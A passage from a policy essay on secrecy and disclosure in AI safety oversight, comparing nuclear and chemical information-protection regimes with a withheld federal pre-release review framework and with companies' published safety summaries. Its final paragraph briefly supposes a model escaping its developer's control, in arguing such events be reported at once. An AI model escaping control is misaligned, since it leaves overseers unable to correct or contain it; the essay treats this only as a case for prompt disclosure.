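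The main criticism concerns how far secrecy could reach. Some nuclear weapons information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that AI research has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear weapons work, which needs materials that are hard to get. It argues that policing secrecy in AI would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible without a robust system for classifying research.

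This criticism is strong against a category for ideas but much weaker against one for security details. Safeguards Information covers how a particular plant defends itself, not nuclear engineering in general. An equivalent for AI could cover who can access a company's weights and how the company detects theft. Another laboratory cannot discover those facts through its own research, and other scientists do not need them. The category would also need the nuclear law's test of harm, because without one it would probably spread to whole documents, as CVI did in the chemical programme.

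#### The withheld federal framework

The White House has adopted the nuclear regime's secrecy but not its annual report, and decided not to publish the framework for reviewing models before release. The America First Policy Institute supports the programme, arguing that it gives the government early knowledge of new capabilities and standardises the companies' existing practice. Critics include Representative Lori Trahan and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the full text on August 7, 2026, and was in federal court over its requests by September 1.

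Developers take part voluntarily, but the government is also a large customer. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the review could become an industry standard without the usual protections of regulation. De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical findings, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself." She points to export controls, where the government has long published the thresholds that trigger a review but kept its assessment methods secret. The NRC does much the same with its design basis threat, which also supports her position.

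### If summaries become publicity

One objection to publishing a summary is that the company will use it as advertising. Banks did this to some extent with their confident summaries of 2015, and AI companies have the same incentive. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI and Anthropic with decent evidence about their safeguards but finds almost no information in Google DeepMind's report. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to actual safety. Grades like theirs are a limited remedy because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions, they average experts' opinions and are not an audit.

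The best reply to this objection is that a checker can find errors in a public claim. METR caught Anthropic's inaccurate sentence about its staff survey because Anthropic had published it. This reply holds only if someone reads the unpublished part and is allowed to report on it. Without such a reader, the objection is largely right, as the banks' record before the 2016 verdicts suggests. The idea that regular checking would make AI companies' summaries more honest is an inference from very few cases.

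### If a protected version invites misuse

The other objection is that companies and officials will abuse any right to withhold. Bayer did, and the federal framework shows how quickly an agency can extend secrecy from its test methods to the whole process. But abolishing the protected version would not make companies publish its contents. Congress could expose Bayer only because the documents existed, and without a protected version companies would probably stop writing such material down, or keep it in files that no law required them to retain.

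Wrongly publishing information is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a company can release a test score later but cannot take back instructions for a pathogen. But a late warning can be useless to people who needed it on the day, as the people living near Bayer's plant did. Disputes about labels therefore should not delay the release of facts that people need to protect themselves. For AI, this probably means that a developer should report at once that a model has escaped its control or that somebody has stolen the model's weights, and explain how it happened once the gap is closed.
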